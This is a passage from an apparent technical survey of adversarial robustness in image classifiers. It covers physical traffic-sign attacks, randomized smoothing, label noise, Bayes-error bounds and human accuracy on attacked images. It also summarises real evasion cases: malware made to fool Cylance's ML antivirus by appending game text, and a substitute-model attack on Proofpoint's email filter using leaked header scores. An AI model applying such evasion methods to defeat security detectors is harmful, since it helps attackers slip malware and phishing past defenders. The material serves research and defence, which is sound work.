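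The perturbation budget was large: 0.1 for the first two tests and 0.05 for the survey of 127 people. The most visible attacks might therefore look better at 8/255. ECLIPSE needed a median of 8,125 queries per image. If a service allowed each account 1,000 queries a day, the attacker would need more than a week for one image, or would have to open several accounts and risk drawing attention.

### Physical attacks

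When an attacker alters a physical object instead of an image file, distance, angle, lighting and motion blur change the pixels the camera records, and a printer can't reproduce every color. Attackers usually compensate by averaging the gradient over simulated versions of these conditions, just as expectation over transformation averages it over the randomness in a defense.

Physical attacks can work when the attacker knows the model. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers made a classifier misread a stop sign in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. But they had the parameters of that classifier, a research model, and it labeled images already cropped to the sign. A car's own system must first find the sign, and its manufacturer doesn't publish the model.

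Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on the traffic-sign recognition of commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025). Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of one system but did not work reliably against others. Overall, the attacks succeeded much less often than the original papers had suggested.

One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed in every frame. If an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames and the sign is in view for 20 frames, the chance of hiding it throughout is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, assuming the frames are independent. Neighboring frames look alike, so the real chance would be higher, but still below 90%. The same memory makes it easier to create a false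 sign, because a brief detection may be enough. The success rate per frame can therefore overstate or understate the danger, depending on the attacker's goal.

### Evasion of systems in use

Security researchers have evaded commercial products without computing gradients of the products' own models. In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber studied a Cylance antivirus product that used machine learning to recognize malicious programs. They had the product on their own machines and could examine how it reached its scores. They found that its scoring was strongly biased in favor of files resembling a certain video game, so they appended text from the game to malicious programs. The programs still ran, and the product classified most of those they tried as harmless.

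In the same year, Will Pearce and Nick Landers demonstrated an attack on Proofpoint's email filter. The filter wrote its scores into email headers, so Pearce and Landers could collect many scored emails and train a substitute model on them. They then used the substitute to find words that improved an email's score. This was essentially the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used on MetaMind's digit classifier, with scores instead of labels. Proofpoint could have made the attack harder by removing the scores from the headers.

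Both of these were demonstrations and don't show that criminals used the same methods. Evidence about criminals is much scarcer. Apruzzese et al. (2023), in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, examined a commercial detector that uses images of web pages to recognize phishing sites. Of about 4,600 samples on which the detector was uncertain, roughly 100 were adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the page, such as a company's logo, and there was no sign that they had used gradients.

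This is about 2% of the uncertain samples, which doesn't measure how common evasion is overall. The sample excluded pages that the detector confidently passed as harmless, so it missed the most successful attacks, which may include sophisticated ones. Still, cropping a logo takes minutes and needs no knowledge of the model, so it isn't surprising that attackers start there.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

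Panebianco and colleagues call the white-box threat model unrealistic because it assumes attackers have full knowledge of a system they can normally only query. Suya and colleagues, citing Apruzzese et al., argue that attackers prefer cheap methods they can easily automate, and that researchers should measure the total effort of an attack. On this view, a developer who prepares for white-box attacks gives up accuracy and computing time to defend against attacks that may never happen.

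Supporters of white-box testing reply that secrecy is unreliable. Parameters can leak, companies release many models openly, and a product that runs on the customer's machine can be reverse-engineered, as Cylance's was. Black-box attacks also improve quickly. A developer who relied on Square Attack's figure of 2,317 queries would have overestimated by a factor of about twenty how many queries an attacker with substitute models needed. White-box tests are less vulnerable to such surprises, although they can also fail if the attack is weak.

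The second argument is the stronger one for judging a model, and it is why claims of robustness should rest on white-box tests. But these tests are worst-case only in what the attacker knows. They usually allow only small changes to the input, and removing half the logo from a phishing page far exceeds a limit of 8/255. High robust accuracy within that limit is therefore weak evidence that the detector will catch such a page. For a phishing detector, testing cropped, masked and blurred logos is more urgent than adding steps to PGD.

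## Noise in inputs and in training labels

A camera sensor also changes pixel values, but it does so at random. In the linear classifier from the earlier examples, with 3,072 inputs and weights of ±0.02, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 lowers the score by 1.93 by giving every change the harmful sign. Suppose each value instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random. Most of the resulting shifts in the score cancel, and the total shift has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

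0.02 × 8/255 × √3,072 = 0.035.

An image with a score of 1.5 is therefore 43 standard deviations away from a flip, so in practice random noise never flips it. Shifts that all have the same sign add up to 3,072 times a single shift, while random shifts typically add up to only about 55 times, so the attacker's advantage is a factor of √3,072, or about 55.

Noise has to be much larger to matter. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 adds to every value a random number with a standard deviation of half the brightness range. (Many values then fall outside the range from 0 to 1, which this calculation ignores.) The score then has a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂ = 0.5 × 1.11 = 0.554 and falls below 0 with probability Φ(−1.5/0.554), or 0.34%. The typical L2 length of this noise is 0.5 × √3,072 = 27.7. The nearest error is only 1.35 away, about a twentieth of that distance, yet more than 99% of the noisy copies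 keep the correct label.

### From an error rate to a distance

For a flat boundary, the error rate in noise determines the distance to the nearest error. Let D be the L2 distance from the image to the boundary. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many inputs there are. The error rate is therefore μ = Φ(−D/σ), which gives

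D = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For the linear classifier, Φ⁻¹(0.0034) is −2.71, and D is 0.5 × 2.71 = 1.35, as before.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this formula in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to argue that adversarial examples are no closer to the original than we should expect from error rates in noise. If a linear model mislabels 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, its nearest error is 0.23 from the original, regardless of the number of inputs. A typical noisy copy is 0.17 from the original with three inputs, but 5.54 away with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error.

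They then tested the formula on neural networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network mislabeled 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the linear prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts.

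At σ = 0.08, the network labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of an ImageNet panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula estimates that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, fairly close to the 0.189 at which a targeted attack found one. But an untargeted attack found an image that the network labeled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, so the error rate for one wrong class doesn't show how close the other wrong classes are.

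### Curved boundaries

A network's boundary isn't flat, so the good fit needs an explanation. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already studied how far an image must move in a random direction before its label changes. For a flat boundary and d inputs, this distance is about √d times the smallest adversarial change. For the linear classifier, that is about 55 × 1.35 = 75. Two valid images are at most 55.4 apart, the distance from all black to all white, so the label doesn't change along a typical random direction within the range of valid images.

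They also considered an attacker who chooses the worst change within a random subspace of m dimensions. The factor then falls to √(d/m). An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a change 10 times as long as the smallest one that works without the restriction, which may still be too small to see. In a demonstration, they changed a network's label for a photograph by adding a faint pattern made of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016".

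Fawzi and colleagues proved that similar factors hold for curved boundaries that are flat enough. They measured flatness at each point on the boundary by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary there and fits on either side of it. The proof requires this radius to be at least 5d/m times the distance to the nearest error at every point on the boundary. That is 500 times the distance when m is 1% of d, and over 15,000 times for a single random direction in a CIFAR-10 image.

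This condition is very strict and hard to check for a large network, and the evidence for it is indirect. On four networks, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of d, the average measured distance was within 10% of the √(d/m) prediction. Two-dimensional slices through the boundary also looked nearly flat, except where the boundaries between different pairs of classes met. A later review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), describes the same pattern as typical of neural networks, with the boundary far away in most random directions and very close in a few others.

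### The isoperimetric bound

One result holds for boundaries of any shape, but it concerns the noisy copies instead of the original image. Suppose a model mislabels a share μ of noisy copies, where μ is less than one half. The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within

−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

of an error. To see why, enlarge the set of errors by including every point within a distance r of it. According to the inequality, a noisy copy lands in the enlarged set with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ), and this reaches one half when r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches the bound exactly. With any other shape, errors can only be closer to the median noisy copy.

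Ford and colleagues compared five networks with this bound by running PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. The median distances they found were already close to the largest the bound allows, so the errors can be moved substantially further from noisy images only if the networks make fewer errors in noise. At σ = 0.6, a median distance of 5 requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵, but a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested at only σ = 0.15 still mislabeled 22.5% of noisy test images.

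The bound doesn't explain why errors are close to the *original* image. A CIFAR-10 model could be correct everywhere within 5.71 of an image and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would land outside this ball, giving an error rate of 1%, yet the nearest error to the original would be 5.71 away, not 0.23. The observation that real boundaries are nearly flat rules out such a model in practice, but the argument doesn't explain why they are nearly flat. It also doesn't explain why errors in noise remain after training.

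A known exception is Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, which resists small L∞ changes but had only 78.2% accuracy in noise at σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had learned to turn gray values into black or white, which makes its decision boundary far from flat.

Noise is still useful for checking defenses. Ford and colleagues tested several of the ImageNet defenses that stronger attacks had broken, including random resizing, and none improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. This test takes little compute and needs no attack, so gradient masking can't distort it. But the MNIST network would have failed it despite being robust to small changes, so a poor result is a reason to suspect a defense but doesn't prove that it's broken.

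### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* uses the connection between noise and distance to build a defense with a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a new one, g, which returns the label f gives most often to noisy copies:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P[f(x + η) = c],

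where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has probability p_A and no other label has a probability above p_B, then no change with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the output of g. In practice p_B is set to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, and the radius becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof looks for the worst possible f. When an attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among all classifiers that give label A to a share p_A of the original cloud, the one that loses the most after the move has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share of A falls to

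Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other f keeps at least as large a share. The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so f can be a network of any size. Most other methods with guarantees have to trace the attacker's possible changes through each layer, which was not feasible for ImageNet networks in 2019.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

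1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get this label.
3. Compute a lower limit for p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 90,000 of the 100,000 copies "cat". The lower limit for p_A is about 0.897, Φ⁻¹(0.897) is 1.265, and the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 1.265 = 0.63. For a CIFAR-10 image, this radius covers changing every value at once by up to 2.9 on the 0 to 255 scale. If all 100,000 copies had the same label, the radius would be about 1.9. A larger radius would require many more copies or a higher σ, but a higher σ adds noise, which makes the image harder to classify.

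*Certified accuracy* at a given radius is the share of test images that get the correct label with a guaranteed radius at least that large. The 2019 ImageNet results, with a ResNet-50 as f, were as follows.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

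Certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy, apart from a small chance of sampling error, whereas the accuracy measured with PGD or AutoAttack is an upper limit. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the parameters and averages over the noise, because it applies to the average itself. Earlier random defenses failed against such averaging.

However, the guarantee covers only small changes. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 color image by 1/255 gives an L2 length of 1.52, which exceeds a radius of 1.0. The usual L∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 length of up to about 12.2.

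Certification is also slow, taking 110 seconds per ImageNet image. A service that needs only the label can use 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds and gave 65% accuracy at σ = 0.25. The method abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker may be able to force it to abstain by changing an image until the vote is nearly tied.

Later methods have improved on these results. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) compares several of them on MNIST. At σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.75, certified accuracy was 69.0% for the original method and 96.9% for SmoothMix, which trains the classifier differently. Another approach uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before an existing classifier labels the image. It reached 90.2% with a pretrained diffusion model.

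On ImageNet, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses this approach with a classifier that has 88.6% accuracy on unaltered images. The 2019 figures above therefore probably understate what is possible now. The MNIST results are little help in estimating by how much, because predictions on handwritten digits are far easier to certify.

### Wrong labels in the training data

Labels can be noisy too. Large networks can learn every label in a training set, including the wrong ones, and often still do well on the test set, which researchers call *benign overfitting*. But fitting wrong labels can also reduce ordinary accuracy. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) reports that random labels in CIFAR-10 harmed test performance, though less so in wider networks.

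Wrong training labels can raise adversarial error much more than error on ordinary test images. Suppose a training photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". A network that learns this label classifies the photograph as a dog, and usually does the same for every image in a small region around it. Few test images fall into that region by chance, but an attacker can alter a nearby picture of a cat so that it does.

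Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved when this must happen. Suppose k balls of radius ε/2 together contain a share c₁ of all inputs, each ball contains a share of at least c₂/k, and all the inputs in a ball belong to one class. Each training label is wrong with probability q. If the number of training examples is at least

(k / (q · c₂)) · ln(k/δ),

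then, with probability at least 1 − δ, *every* classifier that fits all the training labels has a worst-case error of at least c₁ within a budget of ε. (Here δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, not a perturbation.) With that many examples, each ball almost certainly contains a mislabeled one, and any other input in the same ball is at most ε away from it.

For example, suppose 100 balls each contain 1% of the inputs, and 1% of the labels are wrong. For δ = 0.01, a training set of about 92,000 examples is large enough that an attacker can make the classifier fail on every input. Yet if the classifier is wrong only at the roughly 920 mislabeled points, its ordinary error is essentially zero.

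Their experiments agreed with the theory. In one, they made a training set by adding Gaussian noise to copies of one image of a 0 and one image of a 1, then flipped some of the labels. When the noise in the images was large enough for the network to tell individual copies apart, it learned the wrong labels. Over a range of label error rates, its test error stayed near zero while its adversarial error rose sharply. The adversarial examples also clustered around mislabeled training images of the opposite class in the network's internal representation, as the theory predicts. There were far fewer adversarial examples early in training, before the network had learned the wrong labels.

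### Adversarial training and wrong labels

Adversarial training makes it harder for a network to learn isolated wrong labels, because the network has to give the same answer for a training example and the inputs near it. Sanyal and colleagues randomized 15% of the labels in MNIST. An ordinary network fitted all of them, but an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training examples, 994 of which had randomized labels.

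This evidence is weaker than it first appears. If the training set was the standard 60,000 images, 9,000 labels were random, and about 8,100 of those were wrong, because a random digit is correct one time in ten. The adversarially trained network therefore still learned roughly seven in eight of the wrong labels.

The same resistance probably helps explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In training, a correctly labeled photograph of an unusual cat looks much like a mislabeled example, because no similar images share its label. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks often failed to learn such photographs, then failed on similar ones in the test set. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with an L2 budget of 1.0 lowered training accuracy from 99.98% to 86.03% and test accuracy from 95.25% to 81.62%.

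Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit wrong training labels and still have near-optimal adversarial error if the perturbations are moderate. By contrast, *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that fitting noise can make adversarial error very large even when the true model is robust. The two results use different training methods and assumptions, and neither establishes what happens in a deep network.

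### How much harm real label errors do

The theorem by Sanyal and colleagues assumes convenient balls that may not exist in real data. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed this assumption. Take any bounded region that contains a share P of the inputs, and let N be the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover it. With at least

(8N / (P · q)) · ln(2N/δ)

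training examples, every classifier that fits the labels almost certainly has an adversarial error of at least P/4.

N is impractically large. An MNIST image has 784 values. At an L∞ budget of 0.2, covering all possible images takes 5 intervals per value, or 5⁷⁸⁴ balls, which is about 10⁵⁴⁸. MNIST has tens of thousands of training images, and experiments already show a strong effect at that size. Real images fill only a small part of the space, but Paleka and Sanyal calculated that this can't plausibly close the gap between N and the size of the training set. They also showed that a better proof of the same kind can't close it. In a case they constructed, a classifier can fit a number of noisy labels that grows exponentially with the dimension and still be robust almost everywhere, because the training points are so far apart.

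Something about neural networks must therefore make wrong labels more harmful than necessary. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that because a network's output changes smoothly, the error from a wrong label spreads into a wider region next to correct inputs instead of staying in a tiny pocket around one image. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional example, but it remains a conjecture for actual networks.

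They also compared random label errors with ones chosen by an attacker. A chosen change to an input is far more harmful than a random one, but the gap is much smaller for labels. With twice the perturbation budget and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor, random label errors cause at least half as much adversarial error as the worst choice of labels to flip. A randomly flipped label is likely to be near many ordinary inputs, and it makes those inputs more vulnerable to attack.

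Paleka and Sanyal found that human labeling mistakes reduced adversarial robustness less than random ones on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared networks trained on labels from people, about 9% and 40% of which were wrong, with networks trained on the same share of random errors. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. People tend to mislabel unusual images, and there are few correctly labeled images similar to them for an attacker to exploit. Experiments with random labels therefore probably overstate how much of the adversarial error in real models comes from labeling mistakes. Sanyal and colleagues also concluded that removing wrong labels isn't enough to make a network robust.

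### Wrong labels in the test data

Wrong test labels change a model's measured accuracy but not the model itself. If 3% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%. As models improve, label mistakes make up a larger share of their apparent errors. On this test set, a model that is wrong on 1% of images appears to be wrong on about 4%, and three quarters of its apparent errors are label mistakes.

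Wrong labels can even reverse a ranking. Suppose 300 of 10,000 test labels are wrong. Model A gives the true answer for every image and scores 97%. Model B has learned some of the annotators' mistakes from the training set. It gives the true answer for 9,600 of the 9,700 correctly labeled images, and it repeats the annotators' mistake on 200 of the other 300. B scores 98%, although it is really right on only 97% of images. This can happen whenever the training and test labels share the same systematic errors. If the errors are random, a model can't predict them, and they lower all scores by similar amounts. (Images on which careful people disagree are a different problem, because they may have no single correct label.)

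Label errors also affect tests of robustness. If the model correctly classifies a mislabelled test image, the image counts as a failure before the attacker has changed anything, and an attack that searches for the smallest successful change records a distance of zero. At the robust accuracies now typical for CIFAR-10, label errors matter less than the choice of attack. With 3% of labels wrong at random, a true robust accuracy of 71% would be measured as about 69%.

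## Overlapping classes

Some inputs have no single correct label, so even the best possible model gets some of them wrong. Write P(k | x) for the probability that an input x belongs to class k. A classifier can do no better than predict the most probable class every time, and the share of inputs on which this still fails is the Bayes error:

Bayes error = E_x[ 1 − max_k P(k | x) ].

Suppose the label is certain for 90% of the images in a dataset, and each of the others is a cat with probability 0.8 and a dog with probability 0.2. The Bayes error is then 10% × 0.2, or 2%.

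### Why a label can be uncertain

Sometimes the input lacks the information needed to decide the label. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, give the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could show a dog from behind. A second photograph from the front would settle it. Other images show two classes at once, such as a cat next to a dog, in a dataset that allows only one label. A sharper picture wouldn't help with those, but letting annotators give both labels would. Some categories also have no clear border. Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing, has separate classes for shirts and for T-shirts and tops, and some garments could go in either. Defining the classes more exactly would fix this.

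More training data and larger models don't reduce the Bayes error. They can only bring a classifier closer to picking the most probable class for each x, which the formula already assumes. Better measurements can reduce the Bayes error because they change x. In the earlier example with two normal classes and a single measurement, the Bayes error was 15.9%. Averaging two independent measurements of the same quality lowers it to Φ(−√2), or 7.9%, and averaging four lowers it to 2.3%.

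### Inputs within 2ε of each other

An attacker can make otherwise separate classes overlap. Suppose the attacker can change an image by a distance of up to ε, and a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are at most 2ε apart. The image halfway between them is within ε of both, so the attacker can turn either picture into it. The classifier gives the halfway image only one label, which must be wrong for at least one of the two originals.

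Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) used this fact in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* to find the lowest worst-case error any classifier can reach on two equally common classes. For example, four inputs might lie on a line, with cats at 0 and 4 and dogs at 2 and 9.

| ε | Cat–dog pairs within 2ε | Most pairs that share no input | Lowest worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
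| 0.5 | None | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0–2, 4–2 | 1 | 25% |
| 2.5 | 0–2, 4–2, 4–9 | 2 | 50% |

The third column is the solution to a *matching* problem: form as many conflicting pairs as possible without using any input twice. Every pair causes at least one error, and because the pairs share no inputs, these errors are all different. At ε = 1, the dog at 2 conflicts with both cats but can belong to only one pair, so the minimum is one error in four. A classifier that answers "cat" below 7 and "dog" above it reaches this minimum, getting only that dog wrong. At ε = 2.5, no classifier makes fewer errors than one that always answers "cat".

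With two classes, some classifier always reaches this bound. The König–Egerváry theorem in graph theory shows that we can choose one input from each pair in the largest matching so that every conflict involves a chosen input. If we allow errors on the chosen inputs, no conflicts remain among the others, so a classifier can get all of those right. For n cats and n dogs with a largest matching of M pairs, the lowest worst-case error is therefore M/(2n).

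For continuous distributions, the matching problem becomes *optimal transport*, which pairs as much of the two classes' probability as possible over distances of at most 2ε. In the example with one measurement and ε = 0.5, this gives a minimum error of 30.9% for any classifier, which a boundary at 0 achieves.

With more than two classes, matching pairs of examples can undercount the errors a classifier must make. If a cat, a dog and a fox are all within 2ε of each other, a classifier can be robust on only one of them and makes at least two errors, but the largest matching has one pair. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the transport approach to many classes and to other loss functions.

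The results by Bhagoji and colleagues for normal distributions also show that the most accurate classifier and the most robust one can differ. Suppose an input consists of one strong measurement, with mean +1 or −1 depending on the class, and 100 weak ones, with means of +0.1 or −0.1. All are independent and have standard deviation 1. The table compares the best classifier without an attack, which uses all 101 measurements, with the best one under an L∞ attack with ε = 0.1.

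| Classifier | Error without an attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all 101 measurements | 7.9% | 26.2% |
| Uses only the strong one | 15.9% | 18.4% |

The attacker can shift each measurement by 0.1, which reduces the mean of each weak measurement to 0 but the mean of the strong one only to 0.9. The weak measurements are therefore non-robust features, and a classifier that stops depending on them loses accuracy on unaltered inputs.

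### Zhang and Sun's bound

Zhang and Sun used class overlap to calculate an upper bound on certified accuracy. They reason that robust training spreads each example's label over all inputs within ε of it. They therefore blur each class's distribution by averaging it over that neighborhood, and find the best boundary between the blurred classes. Their formula counts an input as an error if it is within ε of that boundary or on the wrong side of it.

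For CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 2/255, the upper bound is 67.49%. The best reported result from certified training by 2023 was 62.84%, which would leave little room for improvement. The gap was even smaller on Moons, an artificial dataset with two measurements per input, where the bound was 85.72% and the classifier reached 84.24%.

Unlike the distribution of Moons, the distribution of CIFAR-10 isn't known, so Zhang and Sun estimated it by *kernel density estimation*, which puts a bump of probability around every image and adds up the bumps. The result depends heavily on how wide the bumps are. For example, if one cat image and one dog image are a distance of 2 apart and each bump is a normal distribution, the estimated Bayes error is 15.9% with a standard deviation of 1 and 0.003% with a standard deviation of 0.25. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which is very few for estimating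 a distribution over 3,072 values.

The CIFAR-10 bound is probably too low. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a model that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, four times the budget in the bound. AutoAttack can miss successful attacks, so the model's true accuracy under attack may be lower. But for the bound to hold for all classifiers, AutoAttack would have to have missed changes of 2/255 or less that cause misclassification on at least 6% of the test images, which is unlikely for an adversarially trained network.

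The formula also fails in the one-measurement example, where the distribution is known exactly. At ε = 0.5, it gives a minimum error of 31.6%, although a boundary at 0 achieves 30.9%. They differ because the formula counts errors on the blurred data instead of the original data used in a test.

In *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), Zhang and Sun show that the limit is less severe if a classifier is allowed to be wrong on a small share of each input's neighborhood. In the same example, allowing errors on 10% of the neighborhood lowers the minimum error from 30.9% to 27.4%, because an input then needs to be only 0.4 from the boundary instead of 0.5. This standard makes sense for random disturbances, but an attacker can search for the 10% on which the classifier is wrong.

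### Whether image datasets are separated

Direct measurements suggest that overlap isn't what makes current image classifiers fragile. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found.

| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual ε |
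|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Every distance is larger than 2ε. The figures leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images in the last two datasets. Even the budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST would not create a conflict. Bhagoji and colleagues had reached a similar result with 2,000 training images from each of two classes per dataset. Their lower bound on the error under L∞ attacks was almost always zero.

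Yang and colleagues also proved that if members of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the class of its nearest member is perfectly robust to changes smaller than r. The changed input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same. They conclude that robustness and accuracy don't inherently conflict on these datasets and attribute the conflict seen in practice to training methods. Adversarially trained networks did much better on training images than on test images, and adding dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, narrowed the gap.

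But the proof requires knowing every possible member of each class, and the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Samples can be well separated even when the distributions they come from overlap completely. Suppose someone fills 50,000 images of CIFAR-10's size with random pixel values and labels each by a coin toss. Almost certainly, every pair of these images differs by more than 0.9 in at least one value. The images are therefore much better separated than real CIFAR-10 images, but the Bayes error is 50% because the labels are random.

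Both findings can hold, because the distribution may contain uncertain images even though no two images in the dataset conflict. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. But it does establish that some classifier could withstand attacks within the usual perturbation budgets on these test sets, so overlap between the recorded images can't explain why current models fail there.

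### Disagreement among labelers

Another way to estimate the Bayes error is to have many people label each image. For two classes, if a share η of labelers choose the first class for an image, that image contributes the smaller of η and 1 − η, and the estimate is the average over all images. The best-known dataset of this kind is CIFAR-10H, which has 47 to 63 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

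In reply to the finding that datasets are separated, Zhang and Sun point out that people disagreed on more than a third of these images. This is weak evidence of real ambiguity, because if every label had a 1% chance of being a careless mistake, about 39% of images with 50 labels would have at least one. The size of the disagreement on each image matters more than the number of images with any disagreement.

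*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why CIFAR-10H gives a misleading estimate of the Bayes error for CIFAR-10. The dataset's creators found the photographs by searching for class names and then shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. The CIFAR-10H labelers saw only the shrunken versions, so they were less certain than the original labels imply. When researchers reduced CIFAR-10 to two classes, animals and everything else, the estimate from CIFAR-10H was higher than a Vision Transformer's test error of 0.05%. The true Bayes error can't exceed a classifier's measured error, except by chance in the test sample or if the model had seen test images in training.

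Too few labels per image cause the opposite problem. An image that is truly a 50–50 case but has only one label appears certain and adds nothing to the estimate. Ushio and colleagues proved that with 50 labels per image, this effect lowers the two-class CIFAR-10 estimate by at most 0.28 percentage points on average. The earlier guarantee allowed an error of almost 56 points.

To correct for labelers' excessive doubt, the researchers keep the images ranked from least to most likely to show an animal, but adjust the probabilities to fit the original labels. For example, if labelers gave 100 images a 30% chance of showing an animal, but only one was originally labeled as an animal, the adjusted probability is about 1%. This lowered the estimate to a much more plausible level. The method depends on the labelers ranking the images correctly, and it covers only two classes.

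Probabilities that are correct only on average can give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. If half of all images show animals, giving every image a 50% probability of showing one is correct on average, but the estimated Bayes error is then 50% even if the classes don't overlap.

The Vision Transformer's 0.05% error rate means five errors in 10,000 images, so the Bayes error for the two-class task is probably no higher than about 0.1%, and models have almost no room to improve on unaltered images. On all ten classes, Bartoldson and colleagues describe the best accuracy as about 100%, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Sun's estimate that the Bayes error for CIFAR-10 is at least 3.1%.

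### People's accuracy on attacked images

Robust accuracy is much further from 100%, and some of the gap may come from images that no longer show their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which their best model failed under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three team members labeled the attacked versions and then the originals. They were right on about 64% of the attacked images on average, 25% lower than on the originals.

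Assuming that people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. That assumption is generous, and three colleagues are a very small sample. The attack also didn't cause all of the remaining errors. If the 25% drop is in percentage points, people mislabeled about 11% of the originals too, which accounts for about 3 of the 9.5 points lost. However, the attack was designed to fool a network, and one designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further.

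The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the original class. An image counted as valid if at least two of four raters (the three people and GPT-4) labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the model. Others no longer showed any clear object.

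Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and people's estimated accuracy to 96.46%. The gap between the model and people is about 17 points either way, so the invalid images don't explain it. The correction also favors this model over others, because it can remove only images that this model got wrong. Attacks on another model would produce different images, so researchers would need to repeat the human check for each model.

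Bartoldson and colleagues also predict that robustness from adversarial training will level off near 90%, close to the human figure. They base this on how robustness grew with model size and training data. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ computing operations, compared with somewhat over 10²¹ for their best model. Such a long extrapolation can't establish where the limit lies, and its agreement with the human figure could be a coincidence.

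These invalid images don't contradict the large distances that Yang and colleagues measured between classes. An attacked image lies near an original photograph but isn't in the dataset, so it doesn't affect those distances. People can see a different animal after a change of 8/255 even if the nearest real photograph of that animal is 54/255 away.

### Changes that should change the answer

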